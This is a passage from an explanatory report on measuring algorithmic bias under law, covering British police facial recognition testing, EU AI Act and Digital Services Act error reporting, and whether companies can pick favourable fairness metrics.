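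The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the requirements for hiring and biometric systems until 2 December 2027. The ban on most police use of live facial recognition in public places has applied since February 2025, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and suspects in serious crimes.

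### Error rates for faces

Facial recognition tests compare error rates across groups at the same threshold, which is close to equalized odds. Verification tests compare rates of false and missed matches, and tests of gallery searches compare the false and true positive identification rates (FPIR and TPIR). Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* describes the National Physical Laboratory's comparison of the FPIR by ethnicity.

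People who agree on what to measure can still disagree about how much inequality is acceptable. As the test of Corsight's software showed, a system can meet a limit on absolute risk while one group's rate is far higher than another's, and a small test may find no significant gap where a larger one would.

The British government has mainly relied on statistical significance. It requires independent bias tests of algorithms it funds, and it has cited the absence of significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity at the settings police currently use, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*. In November 2026 the Home Office described its new algorithm for searching stored images as "without bias". The laboratory's results do not justify such a broad claim, because some gaps appeared at other thresholds.

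#### The British proposals

On 4 November 2026 the government proposed that any technology used by law enforcement be rigorously and independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. An independent watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a police force from using a system that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) would extend the framework to other public bodies and introduce a new code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses such as shops. The Police Reform Bill would put the plan into law in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

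The proposals do not specify which error rates to compare or how large a gap would count as bias. In its consultation on the plan, the Home Office expected the new body to set national quality standards so that systems would be tested before police used them. The body might also set standards for scientific validity, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

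William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics. He supports the plan but wants more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how national standards will emerge, who will decide whether a technology is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. His questions matter because software can pass at one threshold and fail at another. A rule that required testing only at the threshold in the manufacturer's manual could miss a large disparity at the threshold police actually used.

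### Error reports from social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to publish reports on their content moderation. The reports must describe the platforms' automated systems and give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these figures down by official EU language.

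The Act does not define the error rate. A platform might count how many automated removals its staff later reversed. If a filter removed 1,000 posts and staff restored 50 after appeals, the rate would be 5%. This resembles one minus the positive predictive value. It differs from the false positive rate, which also takes into account the harmless posts that the filter left alone. It also omits abuse that the filter missed and wrongful removals that nobody appealed. If one group of users appeals less often, the platform could seem more accurate for that group than it is.

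The reports therefore do not show whether moderation treats Black and white users, or gay and straight users, differently. A breakdown by language is a weak substitute because it cannot separate African American English from other English and need not include Arabic, which is not an official EU language. The figures would not have shown the imbalance between Arabic and Hebrew moderation that the review of Meta found.

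Other parts of the Act could reveal more. The largest platforms must assess risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, and pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers can request access to internal data. But the Act does not require platforms, auditors or researchers to compare error rates between protected groups, and platforms often do not know which groups their users belong to.

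### Does the company get to choose?

Critics claim that a law requiring audits without naming a fairness measure lets the company choose one that makes it look good. For example, the developer of the hypothetical hiring tool could truthfully report equal error rates and leave out the unequal selection rates and positive predictive values.

How far the claim is true depends on the law:

| Rule | What it compares | What counts as failure |
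|---|---|---|
| US four-fifths rule | Selection rates | A ratio below 80%, as initial evidence only |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates, or shares scoring above the median | Nothing specified |
| Illinois and Connecticut laws | Nothing specified | Discrimination, as agencies and courts judge it |
| EU AI Act | Metrics the developer chooses | Nothing specified |
| British tests of police software | Error rates | Mainly a statistically significant gap |
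| EU Digital Services Act | Error rates overall and, for the largest platforms, by language | Nothing specified |

The claim fits the AI Act's rules for hiring software best, because the developer both chooses the metrics and assesses its own compliance. It fits New York's Local Law 144 less well, because employers cannot choose the measure, though they can often decide that the law does not cover them. In Illinois and Connecticut, a court can apply a different measure from the one a company chose. This limits companies only if applicants can get the data, and the privilege ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* suggests that a company's own tests may stay secret.

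There are good reasons not to require the same measure everywhere. Equal selection rates would be meaningless for a police face search, and employers rarely have the data to calculate true positive rates. A single required measure would also encourage companies to satisfy it at the expense of other measures.

Lawmakers could limit the company's discretion without settling the philosophical dispute. They could require it to publish, for each group, how many people the system assessed, how many got a yes and, where known, how many of those answers were right. Anyone could then calculate the measure they cared about. Amsterdam came close to this when it gave journalists access to its welfare algorithm, which let them test it on measures other than the one the city had chosen.
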